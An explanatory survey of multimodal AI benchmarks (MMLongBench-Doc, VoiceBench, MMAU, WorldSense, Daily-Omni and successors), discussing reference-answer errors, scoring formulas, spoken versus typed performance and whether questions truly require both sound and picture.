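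*MMLongBench* (2025) is a different benchmark with almost the same name. It includes document questions, summarisation, fact retrieval and image classification from examples, at set input lengths such as 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists a top score of 83.3 for MMLongBench's document questions at 128,000 tokens, and 69.6 for MMLongBench-Doc. A reader who confuses the two names could mistake 83.3 for the record on MMLongBench-Doc.

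### Errors in the questions and reference answers

The most thorough published audit comes from the AI company LightOn. Veselka (2026), in *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, used a language model to look for contradictions between documents, questions and reference answers. It flagged 342 of the 1,091 questions. Veselka reviewed these by hand, changed 251 and removed 16. The corrected set, called MMLBD-C, has 1,075 questions.

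Some of the errors make a correct reply impossible. One question about the health effects of air pollution in India and Thailand came with a presentation on digital marketing. Another asked what share of survey respondents used the internet more than twice a month. The reference answer was "Not answerable", so a model that correctly added up the three percentages in the document to get 18% would have scored zero.

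Other changes are smaller. A question about how Amazon recognises "least cost" should have said "lease cost". For some unanswerable questions, the corrected set also accepts replies such as "None" or "0". The 251 changes amount to 23% of the benchmark, but the share of wrong reference answers must be lower, because some changes fix typing errors or unclear wording. However, the audit would have missed any error that the language model didn't detect.

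Veselka found that scores on the two sets correlate highly and are generally higher on the corrected one. The correlation is reassuring when comparing models with very different scores, but less so when the scores are close. LightOn's 32-billion-parameter model, a further-trained Qwen3-VL, had an accuracy of 56.3 on the original questions, just behind the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B at 56.7. On the corrected set, LightOn's model led with an F1 score of 57.3 to 56.2. The change of order may mean little, because the two comparisons use different metrics and three runs of another LightOn model on the corrected set differed by up to 0.9 points.

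### The best scores in 2026

Accuracy scores on the official *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* range from 25.1 to 61.9. The top entry, dated November 2025, is a closed omni-modal model with 456 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 42.8 in the original 2024 tests.

LightOn's figures of 56.3 and 56.7, published in February 2026, are lower, but the company ran the tests itself and gave the models up to 336 pages, whereas the default in VLMEvalKit, the harness it used, is 120. The 69.6 on Wizwand would put some system well ahead of the official leader, but the site's overview doesn't give the settings behind it. The official leader's entry is a year old, so 61.9 probably understates what current models can do.

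Human experts reached an accuracy of 65.8% in 2024. They answered only 238 questions about 29 documents, and some of their apparent mistakes may have been errors in the reference answers. A model that scores higher is therefore not necessarily better than people at reading long documents.

### Newer tests of long documents

Several newer benchmarks address weaknesses of MMLongBench-Doc. One weakness is that a correct final answer does not prove the model found the evidence. DocScope, released in May 2026, also scores whether the system identified the right pages, regions and facts. According to Tong and colleagues, 57.7% of its roughly 1,120 questions need several pages, compared with about a third in MMLongBench-Doc. Only 6.9% are unanswerable, so a system that always declines to answer gains much less than on MMLongBench-Doc. In tests on DocScope, correct answers often lacked a complete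 chain of evidence.

Other benchmarks use longer documents. M-LongDoc's documents average 211 pages, but each question needs only one page and all are answerable. LongDocURL has 2,325 questions about 396 documents that average 86 pages. Language models generated its questions and people checked them. This made a larger test practical, but the questions may rely more on evidence that such models find easily.

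*XL-DocBench* (2026) combines very long documents with questions and answers that people have fully verified. The best system scored only 44.0%. Two models with million-token context windows, which read their input in a single pass, scored four to seven points lower. Systems struggled most with keeping track of sets of items and recognising when to decline to answer, so a larger context window alone would probably not raise scores much.

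*VELD-QA* (2026) helps testers find the cause of an error by providing human-verified descriptions of the visual evidence and transcriptions of the tables. A tester can add the correct description of a chart to the prompt and ask the question again. If the model now answers correctly, it had probably misread the chart. If it still fails, the problem is more likely its reasoning.

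## Spoken requests in VoiceBench

The questions in VoiceBench are recordings, rather than text as in OCRBench v2 and MMLongBench-Doc, so the model has to recognise the words before it can answer. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark to test voice assistants and published an extended version in April 2026. It has 6,783 spoken requests in eight parts, which cover general knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The score depends only on the text of the reply, even if the model can also speak.

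### Text benchmarks read aloud

Most of the requests come from benchmarks that other researchers wrote for text models.

| Part | Requests | Voice | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 | Synthetic | Everyday requests with no fixed answer | Judge model, 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | 200 | Human | Questions from a public collection of recordings | Judge model, 1 to 5 |
| SD-QA | 553 | Human | Factual questions with short answers | Share correct, average of two graders |
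| OpenBookQA | 455 | Synthetic | Elementary science, four options | Share correct |
| MMSU | 3,074 | Synthetic | Exam questions from the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, four options | Share correct |
| BBH | 1,000 | Human | Short puzzles in logic and language | Share correct |
| IFEval | 345 | Synthetic | Requests with rules for the form of the reply | Rules followed, average of four counts |
| AdvBench | 520 | Synthetic | Harmful requests | Share refused |

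CommonEval and SD-QA came with recordings, and Chen and colleagues hired speakers online to record BBH. The other five parts, which contain about three-quarters of the requests, use a synthetic voice. GPT-4o rewrote numbers, symbols and abbreviations as words. Google's text-to-speech service then read the text aloud, and the team checked the recordings by hand.

Three experts removed requests that are hard to speak, such as one containing a web address, but kept requests whose answers are hard to speak. For example, one IFEval item asks for a cover letter in the form of a poem, with at least five passages highlighted by asterisks. The asterisks count towards the score, although a listener would not hear them.

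VoiceBench includes only the SD-QA questions that at least one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o answered correctly. This filter removed questions whose answers keep changing, such as the population of Dallas. It also removed questions that were too hard for all three models, so being able to answer them doesn't raise a newer model's score.

To test whether synthetic speech gives a fair measure of performance, Chen and colleagues made a synthetic copy of CommonEval and ran six systems on both versions. All six scored higher on the synthetic one. Five gained between 0.03 and 0.21 points out of 5, but VITA rose from 2.15 to 3.21. Only one of the 15 pairs of systems changed order. Synthetic speech therefore seems good enough for ranking most models, though it can greatly inflate the score of a model that performs poorly on ordinary microphone recordings.

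### Scoring and the overall average

GPT-4o-mini scores the replies for AlpacaEval and CommonEval. It receives the correct text of the request along with the reply, and gives a 1 to a reply that is largely irrelevant or wrong and a 5 to one that is accurate and to the point. Needless detail lowers the score. A good answer to a misheard question also scores badly, because the judge compares it with what the speaker actually asked.

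In SD-QA, GPT-4o-mini and PANDA, a program for comparing short answers, separately grade whether each reply matches a reference answer. Averaging their scores can hide a large difference between them. In Chen and colleagues' 2024 results, PANDA accepted 60.6% of the replies from a system built on GPT-4o, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 91.0%. For a system built on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the figures were 72.3% and 68.5%. The two graders therefore ranked the systems in opposite orders.

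A program checks whether replies follow the rules in IFEval requests, such as a minimum number of words. It calculates the share of rules followed and the share of requests in which the reply follows every rule. If one request has a single rule and another has three, a model that breaks one of the three has followed 75% of the rules but satisfied 50% of the requests. Each share has a strict version and a loose version, which ignores superficial deviations such as an extra opening line. The IFEval score is the average of these four percentages.

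For AdvBench, the scorer checks replies for set refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A confused reply without such a phrase counts as a failure to refuse, even if it would not help anyone do harm.

The overall score multiplies the 1-to-5 marks by 20 and gives every part equal weight:

Overall = (20*A* + 20*C* + *S* + *O* + *M* + *B* + *I* + *R*) / 8,

where *A* and *C* are the average marks for AlpacaEval and CommonEval, and the other letters stand for the percentages in SD-QA, OpenBookQA, MMSU, BBH, IFEval and AdvBench. One system that Chen and colleagues tested combines GPT-4o with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software. Its marks of 4.80 and 4.47 become 96.0 and 89.4. With 75.8, 93.0, 81.7, 87.2, 76.5 and 98.3 on the other parts, its overall score is 87.2.

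The public leaderboard also counts WildVoice, where the same system scored 4.62 out of 5. Including that score raises the system's overall score by about 0.6 points, to 87.8, although none of its other replies have changed. The increase is slightly larger than the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard.

The scale also starts well above zero. The lowest mark, 1, is worth 20 points. Random guessing scores about 25 on the two multiple-choice parts and about 50 on BBH, because the BBH puzzles in VoiceBench have two possible answers. A model with the lowest marks, random guesses and zero on everything else would score 17.5 in the eight-part version.

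### The same request typed and spoken

Chen and colleagues gave most systems every request twice, once as text and once as speech. Two of the systems were cascades, which transcribe speech and give the text to a language model. The others took the audio directly.

| System | Typed | Spoken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o | 89.8 | 87.2 | 2.5 |
| Cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8 | 76.8 | 5.1 |
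| Qwen2-Audio | 63.5 | 55.3 | 8.2 |
| DiVA | 79.1 | 55.2 | 23.9 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 72.6 | 39.0 | 33.7 |
| VITA | 74.5 | 36.3 | 38.2 |

The cascades lose points mainly through transcription errors, and GPT-4o seems better than Llama at inferring the intended words from a faulty transcript. The other models had the most trouble with long multiple-choice questions, which take about 20 seconds to read aloud. DiVA fell from 76.7% to 25.5% on OpenBookQA, which is no better than guessing. Safety training also did not always carry over to speech. LLaMA-Omni refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in writing but only 11.4% of the spoken ones.

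Even these differences can understate what a model loses when its developers add speech. LLaMA-Omni contains the same Llama model as the second cascade but scored nine points lower on typed requests, apparently because its speech training had damaged its ability to handle text.

These open models date from 2024. The best commercial system of the time, GPT-4o-Audio, takes speech directly and had almost closed the gap, scoring 86.1, about one point below the cascade with GPT-4o. But a year later, the gap could still be wide in other settings. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images, asking each question both in writing and in speech. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 59.2% of the written questions correctly and 42.9% of the spoken ones.

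### Accents, noise and hesitant speech

VoiceBench also tested how well the systems handle more difficult recordings. These results do not count towards the overall score, so a model can rank high on the leaderboard and still fail when there is background noise.

SD-QA has recordings from speakers in 11 regions, but VoiceBench's main results use only the American ones. Each system did about equally well with American, British and Australian speakers, but noticeably worse with Indian and Philippine accents. Synthetic accents caused a smaller drop than real ones, probably because the synthetic voices stay too close to standard English. Speaking speed affected results more than age, pitch or volume. In the 2024 tests, models that took audio directly did much worse below half or above one and a half times normal speed, while the cascade with Llama handled speeds from a quarter of normal to double.

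Echo, distortion and white noise generally lowered scores more than differences between speakers did, and the cascade's scores again fell slightly less. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, measured the effect of background chatter as loud as the speaker. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Four models that take audio directly lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the three tasks, judging whether a review is positive and answering common-sense questions. The noise also reversed a ranking on the reviews, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points ahead of the cascade on clean recordings but 5.6 points behind it with the chatter.

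To test how systems handle hesitant and faulty speech, Chen and colleagues used 199 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-4o added the errors to the text, and a synthetic voice read it aloud. The table shows the percentage of its average score that each system lost. The last column is the mean loss for DiVA, LLaMA-Omni, Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and VITA.

| Change | Example | Cascade with Llama | Five direct models |
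|---|---|---|---|
| Mispronunciation | "phenomemon" for "phenomenon" | 14.5 | 21.7 |
| Self-correction | "the nocebo... I mean, the placebo" | 2.8 | 15.4 |
| Filled pause | "What's, uh, the placebo" | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Interjection | "Well, what's the placebo" | 1.8 | 12.3 |
| Repetition | "the the the placebo" | −0.5 | 12.1 |
| False start | "I was thinking... What's the placebo" | −0.8 | 4.2 |
| Grammar error | "What's the placebo phenomenon is?" | 1.1 | 3.1 |

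The negative values are slight improvements, but with 199 requests, a change of about 1% is probably due to chance. The cascade handles everything except mispronounced words almost as well as clean speech. Mispronounced words are harder because the transcript may contain a different word. Real hesitations also disturb the rhythm and melody of a sentence. A synthetic voice reading "uh" may not reproduce this, so the losses in practice could be larger.

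### What a high score shows

The 2026 leaderboard has 40 systems, five of them cascades. This selection includes the top four and several pairs that share a component:

| Rank | System | Audio input | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Direct | 89.39 |
| 2 | Ultravox-GLM-4P7 | Direct | 88.86 |
| 3 | Ultravox-GLM-4P7, reasoning mode | Direct | 88.79 |
| 4 | Whisper large and GPT-4o | Cascade | 87.80 |
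| 6 | GPT-4o-Audio | Direct | 86.75 |
| 10 | Whisper large and Llama 3.1 8B | Cascade | 77.48 |
| 12 | Whisper turbo and Llama 3.1 8B | Cascade | 76.09 |
| 13 | Ultravox 0.5 with Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 74.86 |
| 25 | Ultravox 0.5 with Llama 3.2 1B | Direct | 57.46 |

NVIDIA's model ranks first, but its lead depends on its IFEval score. The cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o ranks fourth, ahead of 32 of the 35 systems that take audio directly. In this cascade, GPT-4o receives only a transcript, without the speaker's tone of voice or any background sound, so a system can score 87.8 without understanding either. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a cascade with a current language model could well rank first.

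The lower rows suggest that the score depends mostly on the language model. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B lowers the cascade's score by 10.3 points, while replacing the large version of Whisper with the faster turbo version lowers it by only 1.4. Ultravox, a family of open models that connect a speech encoder to an existing language model, scores 2.6 points less than the cascade with the large Whisper when both use Llama 3.1 8B. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Ultravox scores another 17.4 points lower.

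Taking audio directly does not prove that a model works differently from a cascade either. Billa compared several speech models with cascades that contain the same language model, and checked whether they gave the same answer to each question. Cohen's kappa measures such agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two systems sort news stories into four topics and agree on 95% of them, where chance would produce 25%, κ is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. Billa found this value for Ultravox and its matching cascade on this task. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, and the language model had misclassified the story. Qwen2-Audio agreed less closely with its cascade, with a κ of 0.54 on the reviews, so the result does not hold for every design. But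 three of the top five systems on the VoiceBench leaderboard are newer and larger Ultravox models than the one Billa tested, and it would be worth repeating the comparison with them.

VoiceBench is meant to test how well models answer spoken requests. Chen and colleagues describe understanding and answering the content of speech as the fundamental ability of a voice assistant, and they name the neglect of tone and other acoustic cues as a limitation of their benchmark. Someone who asks for a recipe or the capital of Peru mostly needs the assistant to understand the words, and a cascade that does this well is a good assistant. VoiceBench therefore seems a reasonable guide for such uses, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model understands audio in general. The benchmark also has gaps as a test of assistants, because it contains only single requests and doesn't measure the delay before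 a reply or the quality of the model's voice.

### Tests of tone, music and other sounds

A test that asks about emotion does not automatically require a model to hear it. Billa used clips from the television series *Friends* with seven possible emotions, and clips from television shows that were either sarcastic or sincere. The accuracy of the cascade shows how far the words alone can take a system:

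| System | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Ultravox 0.6 | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2 | 61.0 |

Only Gemini clearly outperformed the cascade, and only on sarcasm. The open models may still have the necessary information. Ultravox had it but made little use of it. Billa could recover pitch and loudness from Ultravox's internal activity, but removing this information lowered the model's accuracy on emotion by only about three points.

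*SOVA-Bench* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six speech models on the speaker's emotion, age group and gender, as well as on knowledge and the quality of spoken replies. The best scores, each from a different model, were 38.3% for emotion and 37.8% for age, with five options each, and 78.4% for gender, with two. Some scores were below chance because the models often failed to answer the question. A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% on knowledge, against 27.3% for the best speech model, but it has no scores for emotion, age or gender. The omission is understandable for age and gender, but an emotion score would have shown how much of the 38.3% a system could get from the words alone.

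*MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) tests models on music and environmental sounds as well as speech, using 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions for clips that last 10 seconds on average, and GPT-4 added more wrong options. The questions call for 27 skills, such as following a change of emotion or working out which speaker has which role. The best model in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 53.0% correctly.

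*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025), a successor to MMAU released in August 2025, took nearly all its recordings from outside existing datasets to reduce contamination. Its 5,305 questions involve recordings of up to ten minutes, comparisons between several recordings, and the direction a sound comes from. Some have as many as ten options, and 625 are open-ended. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.2%, compared with 77.9% for people and 23.4% for random choice. Models released since then have probably narrowed the gap. Kumar and colleagues say models are close to the limit on earlier tests with short clips, but they also quote scores of only 52% to 60% on MMAU, one of those tests, so length alone does not explain the difficulty.

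Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of ability on the same models. Their benchmark has 2,692 listening questions about speech, music and other sounds, and 6,905 speaking tasks, which resemble the requests in VoiceBench but require a spoken reply. For most tasks, the score is a product:

score = content × speech quality × consistency between the spoken and written reply.

A model with 60% for content, 80% for speech quality and 95% for consistency scores 45.6, so these figures look much lower than accuracy scores and are not comparable with them. Comparisons between models are more useful:

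| Model | Sounds | Music | Speech | All listening | All speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 47.7 | 35.4 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 51.3 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 52.0 | 31.5 | 46.5 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
| LLaMA-Omni2-32B | 12.9 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 16.0 | 39.4 |

Twenty of the 22 models scored higher on speaking than on listening. Step-Audio-2-mini, with about seven billion parameters, matched GPT-4o-Audio in listening but scored 20 points lower in speaking. LLaMA-Omni2-32B scored higher than Step-Audio-2-mini in speaking but much lower in listening. A buyer who needs a model to recognise a smoke alarm or describe a piece of music would learn little from its VoiceBench rank.

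## Sound and picture together in WorldSense and Daily-Omni

The questions in WorldSense and Daily-Omni are about short videos, and a typical one is which sound accompanied a particular action. Hong and colleagues state that every WorldSense question requires both sound and picture, and Zhou and colleagues make a similar claim about high scores on Daily-Omni. If they are right, a model must combine the two inputs to score well, but if many questions need only one, it can score well while making little use of the other.

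### Questions written by people and by models

| | WorldSense | Daily-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 1,662 clips, 141 seconds on average | 684 clips of 30 or 60 seconds |
| Questions | 3,172, of 26 types | 1,197, of six types |
| Authors of the questions | 80 annotators | DeepSeek-R1, using descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Checks by models | Qwen2-VL, Video-LLaMA2 and OneLLM | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, without the video |
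| Human review | Quality-control experts | One person, in under 30 hours |

For WorldSense, Hong and colleagues started with about 8,000 videos and chose clips with plenty of movement and a close match between sound and picture. Annotators wrote questions that range from recognising an instrument to working out why something happened. Reviewers checked each question's wording and difficulty, and whether it needed both sound and picture. The team also used Qwen2-VL, which has no audio input, to look for questions that could be answered from the picture alone. They tested difficulty with two early omni-modal models, Video-LLaMA2 and OneLLM, and revised questions that all the models answered correctly.

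Zhou and colleagues automated most of this work. They split each clip into three equal parts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash described the picture and the sound of each part separately. Gemini then compared its picture descriptions with the whole clip, for example to see whether the same person appeared in two parts. A language model used the picture descriptions to correct the sound descriptions, so that a "generic impact sound" could become a slamming door. Gemini also matched each sound with whatever was visible at that moment. The team checked these matches in 100 videos and found more than 90% correct. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, turned the material into questions and revised them to remove hints.

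Many of the questions could still be answered from their text alone. The team gave them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 without the video and discarded every question that both models answered correctly, about 47% of the total. GPT-4o answers 36.3% of the final questions correctly from the text alone. If the human review didn't change that rate, GPT-4o would have answered about two-thirds of the original questions correctly without video or audio.

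The reviewer accepted about 30% of the remaining questions, so there were roughly 4,000 to check. That left an average of 27 seconds for each, which is shorter than the shortest clips. Several questions share a clip, so the reviewer could have watched every clip once, but would hardly have had time to test each question with the sound off and then again with the picture hidden.

### Scores with one input removed

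A modality ablation is a rerun of a test with one kind of input removed. Both teams use ablations to support their claims:

| Benchmark | Model | Both | Sound only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.1 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Daily-Omni | Qwen3-Omni-30B, reasoning mode | 73.6 | 60.7 | 57.7 |
| WorldSense | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.0 | 34.6 | 34.4 |
| WorldSense | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.4 | 34.9 | 39.2 |

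Every model in the table loses points when either input is missing, but the size of the loss depends on the model as well as the questions. On Daily-Omni, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores five points higher than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash when both have sound, but 11 points lower when neither does. The newer model may decline to answer more often without sound, which would count as an error. On WorldSense, OneLLM rises from 12.6 to 22.8 when it receives sound as well as pictures. Both scores are below the roughly 25 expected from random guessing, so the model probably just produced more replies that the scorer could read.

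The need for both inputs also varies by type of question. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on Daily-Omni, with GPT-4o's text-only scores for comparison:

| Question type | Both | Sound only | Picture only | GPT-4o, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sounds with visible events | 73.8 | 46.6 | 37.6 | 33.2 |
| Order of events | 68.0 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 |
| Context of an event | 72.0 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 28.5 |
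| Comparison of events | 66.4 | 55.7 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Inference about things not shown | 78.7 | 70.8 | 57.1 | 44.8 |
| Reasoning about causes | 81.9 | 78.9 | 53.3 | 46.9 |

When the picture is hidden, Gemini's score drops 27 points on the matching questions but only three on the questions about causes. People often explain in words why they are doing something, so the soundtrack may be enough to answer the questions about causes. The matching questions are therefore a better test of whether a model can connect a sound with an event. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni leads the benchmark's public table with 74.5 overall, but it scores 67.7 on the matching questions, six points below Gemini 2.5 Flash.

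For WorldSense, Hong and colleagues also replaced the sound with subtitles. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.4 with silent video, 39.3 with subtitles and 48.0 with the original sound. They conclude that tone, music and background noise add information that a transcript lacks. This seems right for Gemini, but GPT-4o rose from 42.6 to 50.1 when given subtitles with its video frames, so it beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best omni-modal model in the first WorldSense results, without any sound. Like the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o on VoiceBench, it made up for the missing sound with a transcript and a strong language model.

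Subtitles raised GPT-4o's score by 8.3 points on clips with speech and by 6.3 points on clips with music. Many clips contain both, so a question about a clip with music may not be about the music.

### The Daily-Omni agent

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well separate models perform together without joint training. Their Daily-Omni agent divides a clip into three parts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes the pictures, Qwen2-Audio describes the sounds and Whisper transcribes the speech. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B, reads the question and lists the visible events whose timing matters. Qwen2.5-VL then finds when each event starts and ends. If an event is short enough, the agent collects descriptions of what was visible and audible during it. Finally, Qwen2.5-14B uses all this text to choose an answer.

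The agent scores 61.8%, about the same as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (62.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (61.9%), and well above the open omni-modal model Ola (50.7%). A system can therefore score around 60% even if no single model in it receives both sound and picture. The agent combines the two only as written descriptions.

The team sees the result as evidence that matching events in time is the main bottleneck for omni-modal models. The agent did best when it matched only the events relevant to the question. When it matched every event, it did slightly worse than with no matching, apparently because Qwen2.5-VL often got the times wrong. This shows that accurate timing helps the agent, but it is weaker evidence about other models. Compared with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the agent is three points better at matching sounds with events and four points worse at putting events in order. It also has a larger language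 model, which could explain some of its success on other types of question.

### From average scores to single questions

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.5 points lower on Daily-Omni without the sound, so at least 28.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong. This shows that sound matters in the benchmark as a whole, but not that any of those questions also needed the picture.

Removing the sound or the picture can greatly lower a model's score even if no question needs both. If the sound alone answered half of a test's questions and the picture alone answered the other half, a perfect model would score 100% with both inputs. With only one, it would answer half of the questions and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of 62.5%. That 37.5-point drop is larger than any in the ablations above.

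The averages do set a minimum for the share of questions that a model can answer only with both inputs. Let *B*, *A*, *V* and *T* be the shares it can answer with both inputs, with sound, with the picture and with the text alone, after removing lucky guesses. The minimum is

*B* − *A* − *V* + *T*.

*T* has to be added back because *A* and *V* both include the questions that can be answered from the text alone. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on Daily-Omni, *B* is 64.1%, *A* is 38.7% and *V* is 26.1%. If *T* is zero, the minimum share of questions that need both inputs is slightly below zero, so the scores are compatible with no question needing both. Zhou and colleagues report no text-only score for Gemini. If it did as well as GPT-4o on text alone, *T* would be about 15%, and at least 14% of the questions would need both inputs. For Qwen3-Omni, the minimum is below zero even with that value of *T*.

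The same calculation for Gemini 1.5 Pro on WorldSense gives a minimum of about 5%, or more if the model can answer some questions from the text. The true shares may be much higher than these minimums. But the calculation assumes that a model guesses at random when it lacks information. If the model declines to answer instead, the minimum will be too high.

A better test compares the answers to each question. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EvaOmni*, ran two models on each reduced input, twice each, and counted the questions that all four runs answered correctly:

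| Input | Daily-Omni | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 28.4% | 14.4% |
| Sound only | 25.6% | 14.2% |
| Picture only | 29.4% | 15.7% |

The chance level here is far below 25%. Four independent random guesses would all be right on 0.4% of the questions. If each model repeated its first guess, all four would be right on about 6%. The rows also overlap, because a question that can be answered from the text alone can count in all three.

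Some questions clearly need only the picture or only the sound. One WorldSense question is about where a metal roller door is relative to a woman in white, and both are visible. Another is whether a man named McMahon will return to the wrestling company WWE, and listeners can hear in the soundtrack that he will not. One Daily-Omni question is what sound accompanied two police officers' target practice at an indoor shooting range. The answer is gunfire, which most people could guess without the video.

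These examples disprove the claim that every WorldSense question requires both sound and picture, but they don't show how many questions have this weakness. Hu and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as the share of flawed questions. They also present a rival benchmark, so they have an interest in finding faults. Still, their text-only result on Daily-Omni is hard to dismiss, because two models consistently answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly from the text alone.

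Newer models can also score surprisingly well on silent video. *OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-Plus, given only the picture, scored 57.9 on WorldSense and 68.8 on Daily-Omni, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, given both picture and sound, scored 62.8 and 84.6. Qwen3.5-Plus without sound did slightly better on Daily-Omni than Gemini 2.0 Flash with sound. The gap of only 4.9 points on WorldSense suggests that sound adds little there, but the two Qwen models may differ in other ways. Running Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus without sound would give a cleaner comparison.

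Lin and colleagues made the cleaner comparison on 750 questions of their own. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered 317 correctly when it had both sound and picture. It got 212 of these wrong with sound alone and also with picture alone, so about two-thirds of its correct answers seem to have depended on both. This high share is expected, because the team had screened the questions for this property. Repeating the comparison on WorldSense and Daily-Omni would take only three runs per model and would settle much of the argument about them.

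### Stricter rules in OmniVideoBench and JointAVBench

Two newer benchmarks try to prevent such shortcuts when the questions are written. For *OmniVideoBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 628 videos lasting from a few seconds to 30 minutes. People wrote about 2,500 questions, and 1,000 remained after checks by models and a final human review. One question concerns the position of a poster relative to the person who deployed a certain item in a game. The model has to identify the person from the speech and then find both the person and the poster in the picture.

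Each question comes with a chain of evidence that averages 5.7 steps. Each step relies on either sound or picture, and 54% of all steps are visual. The writers had to make wrong options refer to things that appear in the video and keep all options similar in length and style. The options also had to differ from one another to the same degree, measured by the number of details that two options do not share. For example, "man, red hat" and "man, blue hat" differ in two details, red and blue. A third option, "woman, black coat", would stand out, and a model might use this as a clue.

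These rules don't remove every hint. One question asks why a video evokes peace and prosperity, and the correct option is that the meaning of the song matches the visuals. Hu and colleagues point out that two of the wrong options mention only the song or only the picture, so a model can rule them out without the video. Making this question depend on both inputs gave away part of the answer. In their test with four runs, models answered 16.0% of the OmniVideoBench questions from the text alone, about the same as on WorldSense, but only 8.2% from the sound.

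*JointAVBench* (2025) returns to automatic question writing, followed by human filtering. Its 2,853 multiple-choice questions span 15 tasks and four kinds of audio information: speech, sound events, music and vocal traits such as a speaker's tone. Some questions concern a single scene, while others require a model to connect several scenes or follow the whole video. Separate scores for these categories make a weakness easier to locate than an overall score does. The pipeline was meant to produce only questions that require both sound and picture, but Lin and colleagues' model scored 60.4 without sound, compared with 62.6 for the best omni-modal model in the *JointAVBench* conference abstract, which had both.

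In their own benchmark, Hu and colleagues require a model to give both the answer and the times at which the relevant sounds and images occur. The strictest score is zero for a wrong answer. For a correct one, it is the intersection over union, which OCRBench v2 uses for text boxes, here applied to time spans. The scorer calculates it separately for sound and picture and uses the lower value. Gemini 3.7 Flash answers 79.4% of the questions correctly but gets a strictest score of only 35.1, compared with 94.3 for people. A model can understand a scene without being able to give its exact times, so a low score doesn't prove that its answers were guesses.

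NVIDIA's model answers about 24% of these questions correctly, far below its result on Daily-Omni. It scores 10.5% on the hardest group, which is so far below chance that the scorer probably could not parse some of its replies.

### How filters and annotators can tilt the results

Using a model to filter questions can lower that model's later score. Suppose GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guess at random on questions with four options and give the same answers in later tests. The filter removes the one question in 16 that both answer correctly. GPT-4o was right on 25% of the original questions but is right on only 20% of the remaining ones. Another model guessing at random would still score 25%.

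It is less clear how much this matters in practice. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score 36.3 and 35.6 on Daily-Omni from the text alone, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B, which took no part in the filtering, scores 33.8. The narrow gap is consistent with filtering having lowered the two larger models' scores, but it doesn't prove this. Hu and colleagues' results do show that the filter has become less effective, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 45.1% of the questions correctly in both of its text-only runs.

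The effect causes a more serious problem in the OmniVideoBench study. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove questions that it could answer from a single input. They then report that the same model scores only 31.3 without sound, and take this as evidence that the picture alone is not enough. But they had already removed many of the questions on which it would have done well. Qwen3.5-Plus, a newer model that they did not use as a filter, scored 44.9 on silent video. Some of this difference must be due to improvements in the newer model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the filter.

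Video-LLaMA2 and OneLLM, the models used to filter WorldSense questions by difficulty, score 25.4 and 22.8 on the benchmark. Filtering is probably not the main reason for these low scores, because the three versions of Unified-IO-2, another early omni-modal model, also score between 23 and 26 and were not used as filters.

A model could also benefit if an earlier model in its family wrote the annotations. If Gemini 2.0 Flash misidentified a sound and the reviewer missed the error, a later Gemini model might make the same mistake and get credit for it. This is plausible, but the published scores don't show a clear advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 11.0 points on Daily-Omni, compared with 6.9 on WorldSense and 23.1 on OmniVideoBench, where people wrote the questions for both. The benchmarks differ too much in length and difficulty to isolate the effect. A direct test would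 be to have another company's model annotate the same clips and see whether the ranking changes.

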